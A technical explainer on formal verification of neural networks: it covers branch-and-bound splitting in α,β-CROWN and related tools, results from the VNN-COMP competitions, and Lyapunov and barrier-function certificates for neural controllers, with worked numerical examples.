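In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an understanding of the mechanism to obtain the bound, rather than the reverse. They reverse-engineered small transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy. They tried 102 proof strategies on models from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was small errors with no structure to exploit, which compound through the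 proof much as relaxation errors compound through a deep network.

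## Splitting the problem when one pass is not enough

Even with tuned slopes, one bounding pass leaves some properties undecided because the lower bound is below zero but no search has found an input that violates the property. Branch-and-bound resolves many of these cases by splitting the problem into parts. Relaxations are tighter on narrower ranges, so a bound that is too loose to prove the property on the whole perturbation set is often tight enough on each part. If the property holds on every part, it holds on the whole set.

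For the product x·x with x in [−1, 1], where the McCormick planes gave a lower bound of −1, splitting the range at 0 makes the bound exact. On [0, 1], the plane built from the lower limits is the constant 0, and on [−1, 0], the plane built from the upper limits is also 0. Both halves therefore have the lower bound 0, which is the true minimum. The library has to pick the right plane in each half, because the plane from the lower limits is −2x − 1 on [−1, 0] and still falls to −1.

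### From bounds to a decision

α,β-CROWN tries to decide whether F(x) > 0 for every x in a box. Li and colleagues describe its usual sequence of steps:

1. Run projected gradient descent from a large batch of starting points to look for an input that violates the condition. If one turns up, return "falsified".
2. Compute a lower bound on F with one bounding pass over the whole box. If it is positive, return "verified". Otherwise, keep the intermediate bounds for the next step.
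3. Split the box into parts and bound each one. Discard the parts with a positive bound and split the others again. Return "verified" when no parts are left, or "unknown" when the time runs out.

For F(x) = x·x + 0.1 on [−1, 1], step 2 gives a lower bound of −0.9, which is inconclusive. Splitting the interval once raises the bound to 0.1 on both halves, which completes the proof. If a function has a violation that the first search missed, step 3 can still find it, because the verifier repeats the search inside the smaller parts, where there are fewer places to look.

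The procedure is practical because a bounding pass is mostly matrix multiplications, which a GPU can do for many parts at once. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, auto_LiRPA can bound up to hundreds of thousands of parts in one batch.

### Splitting the input box

The simplest split cuts the input box in half along one dimension. Each half is also a box, so the same program can bound it, whatever operations the graph contains.

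The choice of side matters. One option is the longest side. α,β-CROWN can also use the linear lower bound a·x + b from the last pass and split the coordinate i with the largest value of

|aᵢ| · (uᵢ − lᵢ)

The rule splits the side i with the largest product of |a_i| and side length, where a holds the coefficients of the linear bound. This product is how far the bound changes across the side. If a = (3, 0.1) and the sides have lengths 1 and 2, the products are 3 and 0.2, so the rule picks the first side although the second is longer. Halving the first side raises the minimum of the linear bound by 1.5 in one half. In the other half, which contains the worst corner, the minimum stays the same until a new pass computes tighter relaxations. The rule doesn't account for this tightening, so it doesn't always make the best choice.

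Input splitting suits functions with few inputs, because halving every side of the input box gives 32 parts for 5 inputs but about 10⁹²⁵ for an image with 3,072. The collision avoidance networks from the first section have five inputs. In the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues allowed each tool 116 seconds per property, and α,β-CROWN and two other tools decided all 186 properties tested on these networks. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

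### Splitting ReLUs with a multiplier

For networks with many inputs, verifiers split neurons instead. They split the range of a ReLU's input t at zero, which gives two cases, t ≥ 0 and t ≤ 0, and the ReLU is stable in both. But t usually depends on all the inputs, so the condition t ≥ 0 cuts the input box at an angle, and the concretization formula no longer applies to the remaining region.

One could solve a linear program for every part, but that would be slow. The method β-CROWN adds the condition to the backward pass through a Lagrange multiplier, a number β ≥ 0 that sets how strongly the condition counts. Suppose L(x) is a linear lower bound on F(x) that holds wherever t(x) ≥ 0. Since β·t(x) is not negative there,

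F(x) ≥ L(x) ≥ L(x) − β·t(x) wherever t(x) ≥ 0

The verifier can now minimise the right side over the whole box with the usual formula. The box may include points outside the part, but they can only lower the minimum, so the result is still sound. For the case t ≤ 0, the added term is +β·t(x). When the backward pass reaches the node t, it adds β to that node's coefficient if t ≤ 0 and subtracts β in the other case. Each split neuron adds one number to the computation.

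The earlier example ReLU(x) − x on [−1, 1] had a lower bound of −1 when the ReLU's lower line was 0. If we split the ReLU, the function is 0 for x ≥ 0. For x ≤ 0 it is −x, but the minimum of −x over the whole box is −1, at x = 1, which is outside this part. Adding βx gives (β − 1)x, whose minimum over the box is −|β − 1|. Gradient ascent moves β to 1, and the bound becomes 0, which is exact.

Any β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so the verifier can tune the multipliers and the slopes together and stop at any time. Once every unstable ReLU on a part is fixed, the function is linear there, and by linear programming duality the best multipliers give its exact minimum. If no input satisfies all the conditions, increasing the multipliers raises the bound without limit, so the verifier can discard the part. Enough splits therefore decide any property of a ReLU network, apart from rounding errors and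 properties that hold with no margin.

Splitting also gets past the convex relaxation barrier. The function ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the square [−1, 1]² had an upper bound of 3 that no tuning could improve, although its maximum is 2. Three parts are enough to prove the exact value:

| Part | Upper bound as a function of the inputs | Largest value on the square |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 2 |
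| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 |

### Splitting other functions and products

A smooth function does not become linear when split, so the best split point is less obvious. GenBaB, which Shi, Jin and colleagues developed as part of α,β-CROWN, handles general graphs by splitting the range of a value that enters a nonlinear operation. The value may be one factor of a product, or it may enter several operations, as in an LSTM, where one split tightens the bounds on all of them.

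GenBaB splits a range at the point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines over the two parts. For the exponential on [−2, 2], with tangents at the midpoint of each part, the area is 11.0 without a split and 3.35 with a split at 0. A split near 0.6 reduces it to 2.56, because the curve bends most at the right end. For products, GenBaB uses volume instead of area. Before verification starts, it precomputes a table of the best points for a grid of ranges. This is done once per model and takes about one minute for a sigmoid network and 12 to 13 minutes for an LSTM or a vision transformer.

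The other choice is which neuron to split. Running a full backward pass for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB stores linear bounds on every candidate neuron, as functions of the input, during the first pass. To test a split, it recomputes only the relaxations of the operations that use the neuron and substitutes the stored bounds for everything further back. Concretizing the result gives an estimate of the new bound. An older rule for ReLU networks drops the linear terms at this point, which makes its estimates less accurate.

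Shi, Jin and colleagues tested these choices on the hard CIFAR-10 images from the comparison of tuned slopes. Untuned CROWN could not verify these images, and an attack could not break them. The table shows how many of 100 images each version verified within 300 seconds. The simple version uses the older rule and always cuts in the middle.

| Network | Tuned lines, no splits | Simple splitting | New neuron choice | New neuron choice and cutting points |
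|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 layers of 100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh, 4 layers of 100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine, 4 layers of 100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| Sine, 4 layers of 500 | 4 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| GELU, 4 layers of 100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |

Choosing the right neuron mattered much more than choosing the cutting point, except for GELU, where both helped.

On each of four small vision transformers, GenBaB proved between 49 and 72 images, compared with between 1 and 11 without splits. When Shi, Jin and colleagues allowed only ordinary ReLU splits, the verifier proved just one or two fewer images per model, so splitting the products and the softmax inside attention added little.

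GenBaB also solved a problem from electrical grids, in which a network takes the power demands and proposes an operating plan for the power plants. The graph then uses sines, products and squares to compute how far the plan violates physical limits, such as the balance of power at each point of the grid. Of 23 properties, an attack refuted one and GenBaB proved the other 22. The verifier proved 16 without splits, and 18 or 21 with ReLU splits alone, depending on how it chose which neuron to split.

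### Cutting planes

α,β-CROWN can also add cutting planes, such as the constraint f ≤ x₁ + 1 in the example with two ReLUs, to the bounding pass. The extension that does this is called GCP-CROWN.

The extension BICCOS gets such inequalities from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has proved the property on the part where neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off. Any counterexample must then have a different combination. If z₁ and z₂ are 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", this means z₁ − z₂ ≤ 0, and the verifier can use this inequality in every other part. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, similarly records combinations of neuron states it has ruled out and skips any later part that contains one.

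A newer addition, Clip-and-Verify, uses the linear bounds to shrink parts before splitting them. If the lower bound on a part is 2x − 1 and x lies in [0, 1], the property already holds for x > 0.5, so only [0, 0.5] needs more work. The developers report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that the framework can cut both the problem size and the running time by over 50% when verifying Lyapunov functions.

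### Conditions joined by AND and OR

A property often combines several conditions. When all of them must hold (an AND), as in "the correct class scores higher than every other class", the verifier adds each condition separately to its list of open subproblems and finishes when it has proved them all.

For an OR, the graph outputs one number per condition, and a part is proved once any of these numbers has a positive lower bound. Different parts can rely on different conditions. For example, one pass over [−1, 1] can't prove the statement "x + 0.1 > 0 or 0.1 − x > 0", because it gives both conditions a lower bound of −0.9. After a cut at 0, the first condition has a lower bound of 0.1 on the right half, and the second has the same bound on the left half.

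An implication can be written as an OR. "If ‖x‖ ≤ 1, then g(x) < 0" means that ‖x‖ − 1 > 0 or −g(x) > 0. With this encoding, a verifier that accepts only boxes as input regions can check a condition on a ball or any other region that a function describes. More complex formulas can be rewritten as an AND of ORs. For example, "(A and B) or C" becomes "(A or C) and (B or C)". VNN-LIB files describe a counterexample rather than the property, so AND and OR swap places in them.

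### Competition results

VNN-COMP gives each tool the same hardware budget. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. In 2025, α,β-CROWN came first, followed by NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. LeCates and Wu report that auto_LiRPA computes the bounds in both of the top two tools.

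Thirteen tools competed in 2026. The table shows results for the regular track, which had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 properties.

| Tool | Score | Properties reported as proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
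| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN also won the extended track, with the maximum of 600 points against 574 for Vibecheck. Vibecheck is new. Its developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and it combines tuned ReLU slopes with its own branch-and-bound on the GPU.

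SuperSimple uses auto_LiRPA but never splits. It runs a gradient search, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if all three are inconclusive. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved only 27% as many properties. Part of that difference is because SuperSimple ran on a CPU and took part in only 17 of the 24 benchmarks. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, it proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN proved. On CIFAR-100 it proved none of 127, but the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed that benchmark, had removed the images that plain CROWN could verify.

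Most of the wrong answers came from a few faults. A late bug in Agate corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 86 of its 94 wrong answers on one benchmark of sentence classifiers. α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer was on SoundnessBench, which contains networks with planted counterexamples that gradient searches rarely find.

The count of wrong answers is a lower limit, because nobody knows the right answer for most properties in advance and the organisers penalise a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties of a vision transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool contradicted ACT, but the benchmark's designers had already removed nearly all images for which an attack succeeds, so false proofs could easily go unnoticed.

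### Where splitting stops working

In the worst case the number of parts doubles with every neuron that needs a split, so 20 neurons can produce about a million parts. Whether this happens depends on more than the network's size. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of a VGG-16 image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties allow only one pixel to change. It also solved all 100 instances of a benchmark that encodes 3-SAT formulas as networks, the construction used in the hardness proof in the first section.

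Splitting helps least when the first bound is very loose, because each split removes only a small part of the error. This tends to happen in deep networks trained without regard to provability. On a sigmoid network with nine layers of 100 neurons, GenBaB verified 62 of the 92 images that an attack had failed to break, the same number as without splits.

Networks from certified training can also be hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues report runs of α,β-CROWN on six such classifiers, with 10,000 images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Overall, α,β-CROWN left 5% of cases undecided. It left 14.3% undecided for a wide network with pixel changes of 2/255, but 1.3% for networks trained for changes of 8/255, where training had tightened the bounds further. On a competition benchmark drawn from these runs, with harder cases over-represented, it solved 38 of 60 cases.

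Splitting helps less with some operations. The sign function jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, and its gap, unlike that of a ReLU, stays about as large on narrower ranges until the range excludes zero. In 2026, no tool proved any of the 45 properties of traffic sign classifiers that use this function, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36.

Attention is difficult for a different reason. Each attention score is a sum of many products, and a split tightens only the few products that share the chosen factor. The number of splits needed to tighten a whole score therefore grows quickly with the size of the model. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and three attention heads, and they use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation to make them easier to verify. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 properties undecided after 100 seconds each, for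 pixel changes of 1/255.

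## Stability and safety conditions for neural controllers

A neural controller is a network that takes the state of a physical system as input and outputs an action. The state is a list of numbers, such as a pendulum's angle and angular velocity, and the action may be a motor torque. Each action changes the state, which becomes the controller's next input. Bounding the network's output is therefore not enough to prove that the pendulum stays upright. The proof has to cover the closed loop, which is the controller together with the system it controls.

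To get such a proof, the user writes both as one computational graph. If π is the controller and f contains the system's equations of motion (its dynamics), the state changes at each time step according to

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)) = g(xₜ)

For a pendulum, f consists of sums, products and a sine.

Bounding the controller and the dynamics separately gives looser bounds than bounding them together as one graph. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system in which each coordinate x becomes x + 0.1u and the controller sets u = −x. For x in [−1, 1], u also lies in [−1, 1]. Combining the two ranges puts the next state in [−1.1, 1.1], which doesn't rule out that the state grows. In the joint graph, the coefficients of x add up to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, which gives the exact range, [−0.9, 0.9].

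### Bounding the next states

One-step reachability analysis finds a box that contains every possible next state when the current state lies in a given box. The library does this with one bound computation on g. Using each result as the next input box extends the bound to more steps.

The boxes can grow even if the system shrinks. Suppose the next state is

y₁ = 0.6(x₁ + x₂), y₂ = 0.6(x₁ − x₂)

Two steps multiply both coordinates by 0.72, so ten steps shrink the square [−1, 1]² to a square of radius 0.19. Computing a new box at each step instead multiplies the radius by 1.2 per step, giving 6.2 after ten steps, because each new box includes corners that no trajectory reaches. The earlier example of intervals that widen with depth has the same problem.

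Unrolling all ten steps into one graph avoids this, since the backward pass then expresses the last state in terms of the first. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (*Closing the Loop*, 2026) build such a graph with an extra input at each step for disturbances. They use it to prove that every trajectory reaches a goal set and that none enters an unsafe set at any step. When the bounds are too loose, their algorithm splits the ranges of intermediate states as well as the controller's neurons. It can also relax a function of several state variables as a single node, whereas auto_LiRPA would compose the relaxations of its elementary operations.

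Relaxation errors accumulate along the unrolled graph, so this approach suits short horizons. A guarantee for all future time needs a different argument.

### Lyapunov functions

An equilibrium x\* is a state that the closed loop maps to itself, such as a pendulum balanced upright. Its region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to x\*. A set is forward invariant if no trajectory that starts in it ever leaves.

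A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number, similar to an energy, that falls along every trajectory. In discrete time, it must satisfy three conditions on a forward invariant set S that contains x\*:

- V(x\*) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in S
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S, where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1

After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value. With κ = 0.1, it falls below 1% of that value within 44 steps. If V is continuous and S is bounded, the state must approach x\* as V approaches zero, so the bound over one step is enough to prove that S lies inside the region of attraction.

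V can be a network too, and a suitable form satisfies the first two conditions automatically. For a network φ, Yang and colleagues use

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x\*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x\*)‖₁

Both terms are zero at x\*. The second is positive everywhere else because εI + RᵀR is invertible for any R when ε is positive. The verifier therefore only has to prove that V decreases.

The controller must also output exactly u\*, the action that holds the system at the equilibrium x\*. Yang and colleagues ensure this by computing φ(x) − φ(x\*) + u\*, where φ is now the controller's own network, and clipping the result to the motor's limits. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, found published controllers that lack this property. One for a double integrator (a mass that a force pushes along a line) outputs 0.37 at the target state,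 where the correct output is 0. The target is then not an equilibrium, so any proof that it is stable is invalid.

### Moving the level set into an OR

The decrease condition must hold on a forward invariant set, but α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes. Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout a box B and then looked for the largest level set {V < ρ} that fits inside it. Both steps are too restrictive.

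Under the map g(x) = x³ on the box [−2, 2], states between −1 and 1 converge to 0, but x = 1 stays at 1 forever. No Lyapunov function can decrease at x = 1, so the whole-box condition fails for every V because the box includes states that nobody claims are stable. With V = x² and κ = 0.1, the decrease condition is x⁶ ≤ 0.9x², which holds up to |x| = 0.97.

The second step can make the certified region too small. In the system above where each coordinate shrinks to 0.9x, V = x₁² + x₂² decreases on the whole square [−1, 1]², and no trajectory leaves the square. The largest level set inside the square is a disc of area 3.14, but the whole square, of area 4, belongs to the region of attraction.

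Yang and colleagues therefore take S to be the part of the box where V < ρ, and check one condition at every x in B:

( V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) ∈ B ) or V(x) ≥ ρ

This is enough because any x in S has V(x) < ρ, so the last option is false and both parts of the first must hold. The next state is in B, and its value of V is at most (1 − κ)V(x), which is below ρ. The next state is therefore also in S, so S is forward invariant, and V shrinks by the required fraction at each step.

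For g(x) = x³, the condition holds on all of [−2, 2] with ρ = 0.9. In the second example, any ρ above 2 makes S the whole square.

A graph for this condition returns everything that it mentions in one tensor:

```python
class DecreaseGraph(torch.nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        x_next = dynamics(x, controller(x))
        F = lyapunov(x_next) - 0.9 * lyapunov(x)
        return torch.cat([F, x_next, lyapunov(x)], dim=1)
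```

With two state variables, the outputs are F, the two coordinates of the next state, and V. The condition becomes five OR clauses, each pairing V ≥ ρ with either F ≤ 0 or one of the box's four limits. During input splitting, the verifier can discard any part of the box where the lower bound of V is at least ρ, whatever the bound on F. Parts that cross the level set's boundary need a proof of decrease for all their points, including those slightly outside the level set.

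If the condition holds for one value of ρ, it holds for every smaller value, because V(x) ≥ ρ becomes easier to satisfy. Yang and colleagues use this to find the largest provable level set by bisection, with one verification run per candidate.

### A worked example near the equilibrium

Let the next state be 0.5x, with V = x² and κ = 0.1. The verifier has to show that

F(x) = (0.5x)² − 0.9x² = 0.25x² − 0.9x²

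is at most 0. This is obvious by hand, since F = −0.65x². But in the graph the two squares are separate nodes, because V appears once for the next state and once for the current one.

On [0.5, 1], the first term lies in [0.0625, 0.25] and the second in [0.225, 0.9]. Interval arithmetic gives F an upper bound of 0.25 − 0.225 = 0.025, so the proof fails.

For a linear upper bound, the first term needs a line above it and the second a line below it. The chord of x² on this range is 1.5x − 0.5, and the tangent at the midpoint 0.75 is 1.5x − 0.5625. This gives

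F(x) ≤ 0.25(1.5x − 0.5) − 0.9(1.5x − 0.5625) = −0.975x + 0.38125

The right side is largest at x = 0.5, where it equals −0.106. The true maximum is −0.1625, so the bound is loose, but it is still negative and the proof succeeds.

On a range [0, δ] that touches the equilibrium, the chord is δx and the midpoint tangent is δx − δ²/4. The bound becomes

F(x) ≤ −0.65δx + 0.225δ²

At x = 0 this equals 0.225δ², which is positive for every δ. Splitting makes the bound smaller but never brings it to zero.

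Tuning the tangent doesn't help. Since F(0) = 0, the upper bound must be exactly 0 at x = 0, so the tangent must touch the curve there. The tangent at that point is flat, which makes the bound 0.25δx, and this is positive on the rest of the range. Writing F as −0.65x² in a single node would work here, but no such simplification exists when V is a network.

The condition can be proved on regions away from the equilibrium. The range [δ/2, δ] is a scaled copy of [0.5, 1], so the same lines give it a negative bound. Each halving of [0, 1] therefore proves the condition on the outer half and leaves the inner half unproven. After ten halvings, only states below 0.001 are left to prove. Yang and colleagues changed the splitting rule to favour cuts at the equilibrium, where the bounds need to be tightest.

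The user can allow a small tolerance for the remainder. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues require F < 10⁻⁶ instead of F ≤ 0. Nine halvings are then enough in this example, but the guarantee weakens to V(g(x)) ≤ 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶. V is therefore only guaranteed to settle at or below 10⁻⁵, which means |x| ≤ 0.0032.

The other option is to exclude a small region around the equilibrium. DITL, an earlier method based on integer programming, left out a small box and proved nothing about trajectories that enter it. Its code for a six-variable aircraft model was meant to check all states whose largest coordinate is between 0.1 and 1 in absolute value, but Yang and colleagues found that it used the smallest coordinate instead. It therefore skipped every state with any coordinate below 0.1 in absolute value, which is 47% of the full six-dimensional box rather than the intended one millionth. With the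 error fixed, training on this system no longer succeeded.

### Continuous time

Many physical models give the velocity of the state, ẋ = f(x, π(x)), instead of the next state. Along a trajectory, V then changes at the rate

V̇(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x))

where ∇V is the gradient of V. The decrease condition becomes V̇ ≤ −κV.

In continuous time, the small excluded region can itself be a level set. In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues choose two levels 0 < c₁ < c₂ and require V to decrease only in the band between them. Their V is the output of a sigmoid, so it need not be exactly zero at the equilibrium, and some violations near that point are unavoidable. The tutorial's version of the condition, for every x in B, is

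V̇(x) ≤ −κV(x) or V(x) > c₂ or V(x) < c₁

A continuous-time system has no next state to test for membership of B, so a separate condition must keep trajectories from leaving through the sides of the box. The velocity must not point outwards anywhere on the boundary where V ≤ c₂. This is simple to check because each face of the box is a smaller box with one coordinate fixed. On the face where xᵢ is at its upper limit, the condition is ẋᵢ ≤ 0 or V > c₂.

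These conditions make both level sets within the box forward invariant. Trajectories are continuous, so they cannot jump across the band, and V always decreases inside it. A trajectory that starts at V = c₂ reaches c₁ within ln(c₂/c₁)/κ, which is about 46 time units for c₁ = 0.01, c₂ = 1 and κ = 0.1. It then stays in the small set, though the proof doesn't show that it converges to the equilibrium. In the 2025 experiments, the excluded set took up less than 0.1% of the volume of the certified region.

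A very thin band is enough to prove that {V ≤ c₁} is forward invariant. Invariance is weaker than stability, since the state may move anywhere inside the set.

The 2025 method adjusts c₁ and c₂ during one run, whereas finding the best values by bisection would need many. When the verifier finds a point that violates the condition, it raises c₁ or lowers c₂ just enough to exclude that point. A narrower band makes the OR easier to satisfy, so the parts the verifier has already proved remain proved.

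### How the library bounds a derivative

auto_LiRPA extends the graph with nodes that compute the gradient in V̇, and it bounds these nodes like any others. It works backward from the output, adding one node for each operation.

Take a network with one hidden layer, V = w · σ(z) with z = Wx + b. The appended nodes compute

1. the derivative of V with respect to the hidden layer, which is w;
2. the derivative with respect to z, which is the entrywise product w ∘ σ′(z);
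3. the derivative with respect to x, which is Wᵀ(w ∘ σ′(z)).

The second node takes z as input from the original part of the graph, so the bound on the gradient still depends on x through the actual network. With more layers, the derivative backpropagated from later layers is also uncertain, and multiplying it by σ′(z) requires a relaxation for products.

*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) bounds the product of a ReLU neuron's derivative σ′ and the derivative J backpropagated from later layers. The derivative σ′ is 0 or 1, except at the corner, where the paper allows any value between them. If the neuron is stable, the product is already linear in J. If it is unstable and J lies in [−1, 1], the product lies between min(J, 0) and max(J, 0). The paper bounds it with the lines (J − 1)/2 and (J + 1)/2, and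 proves that no other pair of lines is tighter at any point when σ′ can take any value from 0 to 1. An earlier method, RecurJac, used the constants −1 and 1, which are twice as far apart.

This was tested on local Lipschitz constants, which measure how fast a network's output can change within a region. For a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, the average upper bound was 5,473, compared with 12,515 for RecurJac and 80,240 for multiplying the layers' norms. The extra nodes also need intermediate bounds, which adds backward passes as well as arithmetic.

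The library could treat the derivative of tanh, 1 − tanh²(t), as a tanh followed by a square. On the range [0, 2], the best upper bound this gives at t = 1 is 0.77, while the true value is 0.42. Li and colleagues (2025) instead relax the bell-shaped derivative as a single operation, using chords and tangents as for S-shaped functions. The lowest valid tangent gives an upper bound of 0.57 at t = 1.

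For each state variable, V̇ still contains a product of two uncertain values, a component of the gradient and the matching component of the velocity. Loose bounds on these products are reported to be the main obstacle to proofs in higher dimensions.

### What the proofs cost

The same 2025 paper compares α,β-CROWN with dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas over real numbers that many earlier papers on Lyapunov functions used.

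| System | State variables | dReal, seconds | α,β-CROWN, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 | 3.9 |
| Double integrator | 2 | 359 | 3.0 |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 1,480 | 3.6 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 1,709 | 3.9 |
| Vehicle following a path, large steering limit | 2 | 114 | 3.8 |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | no answer | 76,443 |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane, thin band | 6 | none reported | 209,504 |

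On the two-variable systems, α,β-CROWN was about 30 to 10,000 times faster, but it needed 21 hours for four variables and 58 hours for six. For the quadrotor, it proved only that the set V ≤ 0.2 is forward invariant, using a band of width 10⁻⁵. The evidence for the full condition on the six-variable systems is a gradient search that found no violation. On a twelve-variable quadrotor, longer searches often still found violations, so the evidence there is over a million simulated trajectories, all of which converged.

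Discrete-time proofs scale to slightly larger systems because they need no gradient. Yang and colleagues verified a cart-pole model trained by DITL in 129 seconds, compared with 448 seconds for DITL's integer programming. Verifying their own quadrotor, which has six state variables, took 1.1 hours, although its controller had only two layers of eight neurons. The number of state variables therefore affects verification time more than the size of the network does.

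They also verified controllers that don't see the full state. A second network estimates the state from sensor readings, and the graph includes a model of the sensor. For a quadrotor that measures its distance from the ground along six rays, each reading is a height divided by a cosine, clipped to the range from 0 to 5 metres. The verifier has to cover the estimation error as well as the true state, which doubles the number of variables, to eight in this case. The proof took 8.9 hours.

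According to the tutorial, α,β-CROWN can run existing dReal scripts once the import line is changed, because it offers an interface with the same commands.

### Barrier functions

Safety often means staying out of a dangerous set, whether or not the system settles anywhere. A barrier function h proves this. It is negative on every unsafe state, and along trajectories it satisfies

∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0

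for some α > 0. The set {h ≥ 0} is then forward invariant. A trajectory may approach its edge, but h falls at a rate of at most αh, which shrinks to zero at the edge. The query to the verifier is again an OR on a box: either the inequality holds or h(x) < 0. A second query checks that h is negative on the unsafe states.

A control barrier function makes a weaker demand, namely that at every state in the set some allowed action satisfies the inequality. Take a car at distance d from a wall, approaching at speed v, with acceleration u between −b and b. The obvious choice h = d fails, because d shrinks at rate v whatever the driver does at that moment, so close to the wall at high speed no action satisfies the inequality. The function

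h = d − v²/(2b)

subtracts the braking distance. Its rate of change is −v − vu/b, which full braking (u = −b) makes exactly 0, so an allowed action always exists.

If the dynamics are linear in u, as for this car, the best action is at a corner of the set of allowed actions. The graph can therefore search over actions without an extra input, by computing the expression at each corner and taking the maximum. In practice this limits the number of actuators, since a box of m inputs has 2ᵐ corners.

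Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, verify such functions by multiplying the layers' derivative matrices one at a time, starting from the output, instead of appending gradient nodes. They relax each product with a weighted average of two McCormick planes. Their method covers general activations, while earlier branch-and-bound methods for neural barrier functions handled only ReLU networks, whose derivatives are simple. It also verified larger networks than the nonlinear-formula solvers used in earlier work.

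### Disturbances and pairs of trajectories

A gust of wind or an error in the model can push the state off its predicted path. To cover this, the graph gets a second input w, the disturbance, with its own box. V can no longer shrink at every step, because a disturbance can move the system away from the equilibrium. The tutorial's condition allows V to grow by an amount ψ(w) that depends on the disturbance:

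V(f(x, π(x), w)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w)

Whenever V(x) ≤ ρ and ψ(w) ≤ ν, this condition must hold and the next state must stay in the box. As before, the user moves these two restrictions into the OR. If ν ≤ κρ, the level set is forward invariant, because the next value of V is at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ.

Suppose the next state is 0.5x + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1 and V = x². Since (0.5x + w)² is at most 0.5x² + 2w², the condition holds with κ = 0.5 and ψ(w) = 2w². The largest value of ψ(w) is ν = 0.02, so ρ can be as small as 0.04, which corresponds to |x| ≤ 0.2. No smaller interval around zero works, because a state of 0.2 stays there under a constant disturbance of 0.1.

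Contraction is a related property in which any two nearby trajectories approach each other. The verifier checks it over a state and a small offset to a second state, so the query has twice as many input variables.

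## Learning controllers that can be certified

The stability conditions in the last section take a controller π and a Lyapunov function V as given. Most controllers come without a V, so researchers usually train π and V together as neural networks. This is harder than training an image classifier, where a few test errors are acceptable, because the decrease condition must hold at every state of a continuous region and a single violation invalidates the stability proof.

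### Training on counterexamples

The usual method is counterexample-guided training:

1. Search for states that violate the condition.
2. Add them to the training set.
3. Adjust the weights of π and V to reduce the violations on the whole set.
4. Repeat until the search finds nothing, then run the verifier.

Yang and colleagues measure the violation at a state x by the following quantity, counted as zero if it is negative:

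min( ReLU(F(x)) + c·H(x), ρ − V(x) )

Here F(x) = V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x) is positive if V does not decrease fast enough, H(x) is how far the next state is outside the box, and c is a fixed weight. The violation is zero exactly when the OR condition from the last section holds.

This loss alone has a trivial solution, in which V exceeds ρ almost everywhere and the certified region shrinks to almost nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore pick states that the controller should stabilise and add a loss that pulls them into the level set. They also penalise large weights, which makes the networks less steep and easier to bound.

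Earlier methods called an integer programming solver or a general formula solver in every round to find counterexamples. Yang and colleagues use projected gradient descent instead and verify only after training. The search can miss violations, but the final verification would catch them. Their version of the condition was essential for the six-variable quadrotor, because when they instead required V to decrease on the whole box, the search found violations throughout training.

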